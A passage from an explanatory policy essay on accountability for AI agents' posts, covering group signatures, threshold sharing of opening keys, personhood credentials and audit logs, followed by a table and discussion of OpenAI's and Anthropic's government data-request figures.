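China's planned service splits the link from agent to person across two state agencies. A design with independent bodies could use a group signature, which Chaum and van Heyst invented in 1991. An issuer checks an operator's identity once and gives them a signing key. When the operator's agent signs a post, the platform can confirm that a verified person is behind it but can't tell which one. Only the holder of an opening key can identify the signer.

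The designers can also split the opening key so that nobody holds it alone. Suppose the key is the number 42. The designers draw a straight line that has the value 42 at zero and rises by a secret amount, say 5, at each step. A court receives the value at one (47), a privacy regulator the value at two (52) and an ombudsman the value at three (57). Any two of them can combine their values to draw the line and find 42. A single holder learns nothing about the key, because a line through one point can have any value at zero. Real systems use the same idea with very large numbers and remainder arithmetic, and can set other thresholds, such as three shares out of five.

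The protection depends on how independent the bodies are. If one government can order all of them to cooperate, it can open every signature. Putting them in different countries would help critics but would bring back the delays of cross-border requests.

An anonymous credential lets a person prove one fact from a set signed by an issuer, without revealing the other facts or the signature. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this to show that an account belongs to a real person. Software combines the holder's secret with each website's name to produce a pseudonym that stays the same on that site but can't be linked to the holder's pseudonyms on other sites. A social platform could ban a user once and keep them from opening another account, without learning their name or holding a copy of their passport.

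That may be enough for a victim who mainly wants the messages to stop. It is useless for a lawsuit or prosecution unless combined with an opening key. It also doesn't help people who have no document to show the issuer.

**Audit logs.** A provider can make its log of searches hard to alter undetected by including in each entry a hash of the previous one. An outside auditor still has to check the log, and by then the provider may have disclosed the operator's name.

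Transparency reports let the public see the scale of government demands. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, its half-yearly *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, and Anthropic's half-yearly *Government Requests Report*. The numbers in brackets are requests that led to disclosure, where published.

| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
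|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

Ordinary requests to OpenAI for content and for non-content data each grew about elevenfold in eighteen months, but the total is still small. Pfefferkorn notes that more than a tenth of the world's population uses OpenAI's products each week, so OpenAI received about one request per million weekly users in the first half of 2026. In late 2025 it disclosed data in response to 65% of non-content requests and 83% of content requests. This suggests that it rejects some requests, though it may have had no data for others.

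The reports lack the information needed to assess the first objection. They don't break requests down by agency or suspected offence, and they omit the separate count of reverse warrants that EFF wants AI companies to publish. US law also allows companies to report national security demands only in broad ranges, such as OpenAI's "0-249" for late 2025. Reddit, by contrast, counts Homeland Security's administrative subpoenas separately, and received 21 in the second half of 2025. EFF's list, which draws on such reports, includes 11 Reddit accounts from that period that had posted content critical of ICE, and three subpoenas that the government withdrew after Reddit objected. If OpenAI and Anthropic published the same breakdown, outsiders could start to tell whether governments were using the companies' records to find people like Paul or people like the Reddit user.
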